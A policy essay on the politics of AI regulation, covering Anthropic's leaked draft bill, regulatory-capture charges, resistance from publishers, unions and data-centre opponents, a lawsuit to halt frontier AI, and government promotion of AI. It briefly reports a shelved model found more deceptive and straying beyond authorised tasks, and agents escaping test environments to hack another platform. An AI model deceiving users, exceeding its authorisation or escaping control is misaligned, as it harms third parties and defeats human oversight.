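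Anthropic wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one it has chosen for itself. This makes sense for a company that would slow down a lot if its rivals did but could slow down only a little on its own, though it looks hypocritical if the company's only motive is fear of AI. The steps Anthropic has taken cost too much to be only publicity, but they also benefit the company. Better security for a model's weights, for instance, protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public.

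OpenAI also made a sacrifice in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes its safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some revenue, though it released a successor in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so any company with a reputation to protect might have held it back. The episode shows that OpenAI will delay a model it considers faulty, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would delay one that customers liked and only safety researchers feared.

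It is hard to tell from timing alone whether the warnings are aimed at investors. Scientific American noted that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. But the November essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to raise the price of the initial sale. Anthropic's stock rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors may have liked the plan, expected the delay to cost little, or been reacting to something else. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have described how powerful its models were without also asking that the government have the authority to stop it from training the next one.

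### The bill that leaked

A company's private lobbying is a better test of what regulation it wants than its public essays are, because lawmakers can pass a draft bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

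Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

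| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, possibly licences | No standards or licences | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, including a court case | Only through a court, for imminent danger | Government can block release, training and internal use |
| State laws | Narrow override, and only under a rigorous federal law | Override of state laws on frontier AI | States free to go further in most areas |

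The lack of licences matters because the companies could choose and pay their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the draft, the Commerce Department couldn't set standards for evaluators.

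Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but the FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

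The draft fits poorly with the view that Anthropic mainly wants to burden its competitors, because cheap, undemanding audits would have lowered costs for smaller developers too. It fits much better with a wish to head off harsher rules, since stronger state laws were on the way and under the draft only Congress could have tightened the rules later. That motive explains the June proposals less easily, because they went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted.

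Hashim offers a different explanation, that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic and the company was trying to protect itself. Anthropic could still sincerely fear AI, since a company may want strong rules but distrust the officials who would apply them. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism. But safeguards that make it hard to block Anthropic's models for political reasons also make it hard to block any company's models when there is good reason to.

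Anthropic's replies were somewhat inconsistent. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework and that Congress should act on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within three days of the leak, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the framework but left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz responds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. A weak draft can become lawmakers' starting point for bargaining.

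In December Amodei went further and said that he had never read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he explained that congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had gone beyond the task. He took responsibility for presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and for making the override of state laws too broad. He said that if Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

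That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement. It would also mean Anthropic gave lawmakers a weak text on its central political issue that its chief executive hadn't checked. The November essay is much stronger on all three points in the table, though it came after the backlash. A new draft bill with the essay's terms would be better evidence that the company had meant them all along.

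Anthropic's lobbying in the states suggests that it wants more than a weak national law. Amodei says the company promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped Illinois pass the country's strongest law, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report. But a state law can require little change from the companies that support it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

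OpenAI's proposals also became less demanding in one respect. When superhuman AI seemed up to ten years away, its leaders wanted an authority that could restrict deployment, but in 2026 the company proposed an evaluator that could not block a model. Khan notes that OpenAI described the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests meant to replace them. If Congress passed the override first, working state laws would disappear before the federal system was ready. That order would suit a company trying to prevent harsher rules, whatever OpenAI intended.

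### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge could be true even if no one is lying, because the leading company stays ahead if every company slows down equally. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's fears are real but objects that Anthropic wants to help set the speed of a race it is winning.

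OpenAI is open to the same charge because it suggested that companies help the government develop methods for measuring their own models. Khan warns that if an agency keeps updating its standards, whoever knows the technology best can keep influencing it. She also thinks audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" just as a startup tries to join the frontier. OpenAI promised to protect startups, but it didn't say how large a company must be for the rules to apply or who would pay.

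Some of Amodei's critics think his real target is open-weight AI. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor the government can withdraw it, so a power to reverse releases favors companies like Anthropic that keep their models on their own servers. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips. There is a national-security case for these controls, but they would also directly raise costs for Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Of everything he has asked for, they best fit the motive of raising rivals' costs.

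Anthropic's size thresholds partly address this accusation. Suppose compliance costs each developer $20 million a year. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 4% of its AI revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, would spend about 0.03%. This would put the smaller company at a disadvantage but is unlikely to drive it out of business. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a modest research budget would fall below the thresholds and pay nothing.

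The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than the companies behind it. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a company catching up could use its newest model for research immediately while the leader waited. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that had captured its regulator would instead want compliance with the law to protect it from lawsuits.

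Other companies' behaviour also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Amodei says every large AI company intensely disliked SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that California considered in 2024. If safety regulation reliably protected big companies from small ones, more of the big ones should have welcomed it. But Amodei is not neutral about his rivals, and his own role also illustrates what critics dislike. He wrote several possible structures for the bill, drafted most of Anthropic's letter requesting amendments and telephoned the governor, who later vetoed the bill.

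The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against Anthropic and OpenAI's role in helping write the rules than against the November plan itself. Congress could adopt a waiting period and let an independent agency decide how long it lasts, what it covers and who qualifies as an evaluator. That would answer most of Karpf's objection while keeping the waiting period.

### Why similar companies disagree

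OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, but in June 2026 OpenAI wanted an evaluator without the power to stop a release, while Anthropic wanted the government to have that power. Part of the difference may come from hiring. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then become more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that attracts staff this way loses more by opposing regulation than one whose recruits came for other reasons.

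The same rule can also affect companies' businesses differently. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so a general slowdown could reduce its sales whichever developer was ahead. A power to recall models would be a greater threat to a company that releases open weights. Slowing every developer could remove a trailing company's best chance of catching up, while slowing only the leader would help it. These interests help explain why Anthropic has funded a political counterweight to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules.

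A company's existing practices may matter most. Anthropic already gives evaluators from METR the kind of access its employees have, and it now wants the law to require this of every frontier company. Such a law would change little for Anthropic but would require more secretive rivals to give outside evaluators access. The same is true of any safety measure that a company adopts before its competitors. Even a company that acts early out of concern for safety will later gain from making the measure compulsory, so we can't tell from its support for such a law alone whether concern or advantage came first.

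## Who has reason to resist AI outside the companies that build it?

Many people outside the AI industry stand to lose from it. A legal publisher may lose subscribers, an actor may lose work to a copy of their own voice, and a town may get a noisy data centre that strains its power grid. Olson's theory predicts that small groups with large stakes will organise first. But the groups that have managed to delay AI usually also control something its developers or users need, such as a copyright, a licence to practise or a building permit. Freelance translators and junior office staff have a lot to lose but control none of these.

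### Why threatened businesses often end up buying AI

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes" summarising the points of law in court opinions. In 2020 it sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used thousands of headnotes to train a competing AI search engine. Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the costs of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The lawsuit removed a competitor years before a judge rejected Ross's argument that its training was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026.

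Thomson Reuters was not trying to stop AI in general. A month before it won the appeal, it launched its own $40 million legal model, built on Alibaba's Qwen (Blake, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Launches $40M LLM Built on Qwen*). It also sells a platform built on Anthropic's Claude, and products that use generative AI now account for 32% of its annual contract value.

A business in this position has to choose between fighting the AI company and making a deal with it. In an invented example, a publisher earns $100 million a year, and a new AI product will cut that to $60 million. A lawsuit costs the equivalent of $10 million a year and has a 30% chance of keeping the product off the market. On average, suing leaves the publisher with $62 million a year, only $2 million more than doing nothing. If the AI company offers $20 million a year for a licence, the publisher would earn $80 million a year by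 accepting, and suing would be better only if the chance of winning were above 75%. Even a win may not help for long, since another developer can release a similar product.

The threat of a lawsuit raises the price of a licence, so a business may sue mainly to get a better deal. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to launch a licensed service with it. Fighting to the end makes more sense when, as in the Ross case, the business owns something the AI product needs and the rival is too small to outlast it in court.

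Authors who sue Anthropic face a much richer opponent, and each has little at stake. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had used to train Claude (ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Few authors would sue Anthropic alone for that amount, but a class action gets around Olson's problem by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone, with lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds. Three authors began the case, and authors or publishers have since claimed 91% of the books.

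The $1.5 billion settlement probably won't slow AI down much. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic was wrong to get millions of them from pirate websites. A developer can avoid that problem by buying the books.

The Ross ruling could eventually hurt developers more, because it concerned the training itself. But Ross's product competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate new content, so courts may treat chatbots differently. Music publishers are pressing a $3 billion claim against Anthropic over sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. Writers disagree about how far copyright should reach. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their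 work to circulate widely, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

### Licences and union contracts

Licensed professions have an advantage over publishers because the law already forbids outsiders to do their work. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state's association of social workers supported the law, which protects its members from competition and may also protect patients from bad advice. But the ban is hard to apply to general chatbots that people tell about their troubles, and these may be the bigger competitor.

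Unions have to win similar limits by bargaining. Video-game performers struck for more than ten months in 2024 and 2025, mainly over AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a contract in July 2025 that requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of their voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use the replicas to replace them.

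A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, and only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so most people whose jobs AI threatens would have to organise before they could bargain.

### When delay worked in the past

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a history of resistance to new technologies, describes a long American campaign against margarine. Congress taxed margarine in 1886 to protect dairy farmers. In 1902 it raised the tax to 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured yellow to look like butter, and many states banned the yellow kind. The dairy farmers succeeded for decades because they were numerous, organised and spread across many states, while margarine had few political allies. Manufacturers later switched from imported oils to American cottonseed and soybean oil, which gave other farmers a reason to defend margarine.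 Congress repealed the federal taxes in 1950.

Juma also describes a strike against recorded music, which was taking work from live bands. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians told its members to stop making records. The last big record companies gave in after more than two years and agreed to pay royalties into a union fund for unemployed musicians. The strike won compensation because companies could hardly make new records without musicians, but it did nothing to stop records from spreading. Today's writers and actors have less leverage, because AI companies have already trained models on much of their past work.

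The Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, failed much faster. Carl Benedikt Frey points out in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that they had no political power and the government sent troops against them, partly because it thought Britain's trade depended on mechanisation. AI's opponents are better placed than the Luddites because they can vote, but worse placed than the dairy farmers because AI already has rich investors and the support of governments that see it as a source of national power.

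### Neighbours with a veto

Local opponents of data centres, the buildings that house AI's computing power, have been more successful. One community bears the noise and the demand for water and electricity, while the benefits of AI are spread among users everywhere. Industry usually has the advantage of being the concentrated interest, but here the neighbours have that advantage, and their local council can also refuse permission.

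*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia found more than 300 local moratoriums on data centres in force across 45 states in early November 2026. The moratoriums most often last a year, and officials commonly say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. Local voters have backed such controls in 46 of 47 ballot measures, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). A law signed on 3 December speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centres typically don't need those permits, so state and local governments still decide whether to allow them.

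Counting moratoriums overstates their effect. Some governments now impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*), and a ban has no effect where no developer wants to build. Cancelled projects are a better measure. In the third quarter of 2026, community opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

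Opposition has also reached the places where developers most want to build. In November, supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's data centre capital, voted to delay approvals for new data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Loudoun collects a lot of tax from data centres, so its pause is stronger evidence of opposition than one in a county with no such revenue to lose.

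A developer blocked in one place can often build in another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre that would have used city water. The developer switched to a design that needs far less water and continued with the project outside the city limits.

A statewide ban is harder to get around than a local one, and New York has paused new hyperscale (very large) data centres. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that leaders of other states were hesitant to follow. A governor has to weigh the whole state's tax revenue and construction jobs, while a town council answers mainly to the people who would live next door.

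### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Some opponents want to stop the development of stronger AI. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order barring further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). Lawsuits are practical for small campaign groups because they don't require mobilising millions of people who each have only a little to gain.

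The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop business practices that break other laws. The plaintiffs say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health of a whole community or to its use of property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

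- having AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

Private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may well survive.

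Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins its evidence of harm with a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders for evidence of future danger, and also quotes the warning about insurance from Anthropic's prospectus. If such statements help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will have a reason to advise against making them, and the public could hear less about the risks.

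The plaintiffs will probably struggle to get the order they want, which would stop a whole industry mainly because of harm that hasn't happened yet. California courts have used nuisance law against an industry before, and three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to clean it up, but that paint had already poisoned children. The hacking incidents are the plaintiffs' strongest evidence, though they might justify only a narrower order, such as one requiring safer testing. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

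AI companies also face the opposite accusation. An antitrust suit filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally coordinated to slow AI down, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). If both suits succeeded, the companies could not continue as they are or agree with one another to slow down.

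Litigation can influence a company before any verdict. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It may have paused because of the July incident rather than Florida's request, but a pending case makes it riskier to carry on as before.

### Do limits on AI's uses slow its development?

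The Illinois law and the SAG-AFTRA contract restrict how people may use AI but leave developers free to train stronger models. Limits on use could still slow development by making AI less profitable, but they would have to be very broad. If they halved the commercial prize in Gan's race model and left everything else at stake unchanged, the model's formula implies that a racing lab would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by about 5.8 percentage points, instead of 8.3. The labs would still have a strong incentive to race, and no union or profession is close to blocking half of AI's commercial value. Unions and professions also have no say in how AI companies use AI for their own research, the use that could speed up development most.

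Opposition to data centres is more likely to slow development because it limits computing power, which developers need to train models as well as to serve customers. But the effect is small while computing power grows quickly. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, losing a tenth of it sets developers back by about a month, and losing half sets them back by six. Local bans could eventually have that much effect if they spread to most of the good sites, but some of the lost capacity would move abroad.

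Resistance to particular uses of AI can also end up helping AI companies. A publisher that earns $20 million a year from a licence has a reason to want the AI company to prosper, and a profession that controls how its members use AI may stop objecting to better models. The remaining opponents would then mostly be people who have nothing to bargain with.

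## Why do governments promote advanced AI?

National governments have mostly been trying to get more data centres built, while town councils have been blocking them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster environmental permits for data centres. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) contrasts this with 2023, when the same group drew up a code of conduct for developers that covered testing for biological threats and self-replicating models. Trump's return to office explains part of the change, but France had turned against strict AI rules more than a year earlier.

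Governments promote AI by funding it and removing obstacles. The sums below come from official announcements in 2025. They measure different things, so they are a better guide to what each government funds than to its total spending.

| | Public money | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion requested for military autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 | Faster permits, fewer rules |
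| China | National AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | State purchases, lenient rules for developers |
| European Union | €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", within a mostly private €200 billion target | Withdrawal of a planned law on AI liability |
| United Arab Emirates | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for digital government in Abu Dhabi, 2025 to 2027 | State-backed AI companies, deals for American chips |

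The American figure leaves out most of what the government does for AI companies. Private investors already pay for the data centres, including Stargate, a plan worth up to $500 billion that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, such as finding regulations to repeal, but no new budget. China attracts far less private AI investment than the United States, which is probably one reason its government invests directly.

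### Military advantage

Armed forces want AI to find weaknesses in enemy computer systems, sort intelligence and steer drones that have lost contact with their operators. Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion was for drones and other autonomous vehicles. Its awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier AI companies are small by comparison.

Armed forces benefit from AI only if they use it, so governments also push them to adopt it faster. The White House told defence and intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by American security services with adoption by competing and hostile ones. In 2025, NATO set a goal of putting new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to do so, according to Kraus.

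When two governments are rivals, one side's progress in AI gives the other a reason to continue developing it. Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks in Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This can happen even if neither government plans an attack, because each only has to doubt that the other will hold back.

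Military buyers have a reason to want some kinds of safety research. The Action Plan includes a defence programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. But military buyers may still want reliable weapons before their enemies have them.

### Growth and tax revenue

If AI added half a percentage point to growth in a $30 trillion economy, output would be $150 billion higher after a year. A government that collects 17% of output in tax would gain about $25 billion. This is a strong incentive to promote AI, though the gain depends on who earns the extra income. The US federal government raises most of its revenue from individual incomes and payrolls, so if AI shifted income from wages to lightly taxed profits, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy.

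The White House expects some workers to lose their jobs. In the Action Plan, it told agencies to study AI's effects on employment and to pay for rapid retraining, using existing funds where possible. These measures are cheap compared with the gains it hopes for.

European governments worry more about missing the AI boom. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023 the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and by the end of that year France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, previously President Macron's digital minister, warned that compliance costs could "kill Mistral". Kraus thinks the company helps explain France's reversal. The timing fits, but ChatGPT's release between the two positions also changed many governments' view of AI's value.

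The United Arab Emirates wants income that doesn't depend on oil. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use American chips. Abu Dhabi's government expects its digital strategy to add more than 24 billion dirhams to the economy by 2027, nearly twice what it plans to spend, though governments' forecasts for their own programmes tend to be optimistic.

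### Prestige

Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On 29 September 2026, he launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The renaming is unusually clear evidence of a desire for prestige, because it doesn't improve AI models or enrich the companies that make them.

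Governments also promote AI for prestige, though this motive is usually hard to separate from others. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, which brought publicity but may also have attracted investors. France announced more than €100 billion of investment around the time of the AI summit it hosted in 2025. Governments seeking prestige probably favour projects that look impressive over useful ones, since leaders get more attention for opening a huge data centre than for shortening queues at tax offices.

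### Surveillance and administrative control

Governments also promote AI because it helps them govern. The best evidence comes from China and predates today's chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases helped the companies that sold it.

The study combined three kinds of records. News reports covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A Chinese finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts included 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. Software registrations showed what those companies developed. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

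Places with unrest bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. But unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth. The researchers found similar results when they counted only the unrest predicted by the weather, which affects whether people gather to protest but which local officials can't control.

The study used the weather again to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have this effect. Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers and shifted hiring towards skilled desk jobs.

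The companies benefited too. Two years after its first security contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give a company data and revenue that it can also use for other products. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI companies lost out.

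The weather method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest, but a flood, for example, might also change a local government's budget. The researchers inferred political motives from the timing of contracts, and most of the new software was small improvements. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Still, the study is good evidence that a government can promote an AI industry by buying tools of control from it.

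Language models could be useful to officials in more ways than facial recognition, since they can read messages and complaints as well as identify faces. Democracies want AI for administration too. In the Action Plan, the White House called for faster adoption across the federal government and told agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Officials have to decide what counts as bias, which gives them some influence over the models' output.

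### Short horizons

Many of AI's benefits, such as construction jobs and investment, arrive within a politician's term of office, while a catastrophe may come much later. Suppose a safety rule costs the economy $20 billion a year and, from its fifth year, prevents an average of $60 billion a year in harm. Over ten years, the country would gain a net $160 billion, but a president with three years left in office would see $60 billion of costs and no benefits.

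The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 fits this pattern. It followed a series of serious AI safety failures, but it relied on the companies to police themselves and left "laws or regulations" for later. It cost the economy almost nothing while Trump was in office.

Xi Jinping has no term limit and Abu Dhabi's rulers never face an election, yet they promote AI about as eagerly as elected leaders do, so short terms in office can't be the main reason governments promote it. A ruler who expects to be in power in 2040 has more reason to fear a disaster years from now, but can also expect to benefit from AI's later gains.

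### The race as a political argument

Politicians and companies often defend these policies by pointing to a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up safety rules to win the race and plans to deal with the risks afterwards.

Both main parties in the United States make some version of the argument that the country must compete with China in AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. The argument predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

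Chinese leaders use similar language. In 2018, Xi told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. When China issued its rules on generative AI in 2023, regulators dropped a plan to license every service in advance, which would have slowed companies down. They kept security assessments and the requirement to follow "core socialist values", which protect the party. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that such laws do little to protect the public but help the industry by giving it information and coordinating support for it.

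The argument makes each government wary of international limits that might bind it more than its rival. US officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian states would ignore it, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of serious risks from frontier AI, but according to Abiri, their only binding commitment was to meet again.

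A hypothetical example shows why two governments might both deregulate and regret it. Suppose a safety rule prevents $20 billion of expected harm in each country but slows its developers by three months, and each month of lead earns the leading country $10 billion and costs the other the same amount. A government that drops the rule alone gains $30 billion from the lead and loses $20 billion of protection, a net gain of $10 billion. If its rival has already dropped the rule, the government loses $30 billion by keeping its own rule and $20 billion by dropping it. Both therefore drop the rule. Neither gains a lead, and each is $20 billion worse off than if both had kept it.

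A government gains by deregulating only if *mv > h*, where *m* is the number of months saved, *v* is the value of each month of lead and *h* is the extra harm. Abiri thinks that supporters of the AI race overestimate *m* and *v* and underestimate *h*.

Abiri cites a chatbot ranking as evidence on the value of a lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power alone determined progress and doubled every six months, that would give it a lead of about 20 months. But the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and cheaper techniques let followers catch up.

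Those figures may understate what a lead is worth now. They come from a time when AI did much less of the research behind new models. If models speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. A short lead also makes people more afraid of losing it, so a nervous official could read Abiri's evidence as a reason to race harder.

How much regulation slows AI development depends on the rule. Abiri argues that good rules can help innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. A 30-day review before release delays a developer by at most a month, and by less if it keeps training its next model in the meantime. Requiring government approval for every training run could cause much longer delays. Politicians tend to cite the AI race as an objection to regulation in general, though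 it is a reasonable objection only to some rules.

In November 2026, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

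The United States and China are rivals in AI. Both governments treat it as a military technology, and each tries to keep some of its own technology from the other. But rivals can accept a limit that applies to both and doesn't make either lose a lead. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

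### Export controls

Export controls help a government stay ahead by slowing its rival. Chinese companies can train a model as well on chips rented in Malaysia as on chips in Shanghai, so the United States has tightened its controls to stop them from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't apply to computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

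A US rule on chip exports both restrains China and promotes American business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires extra licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which are meant to stop buyers there from passing the chips on. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, provided that the sales are reported, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

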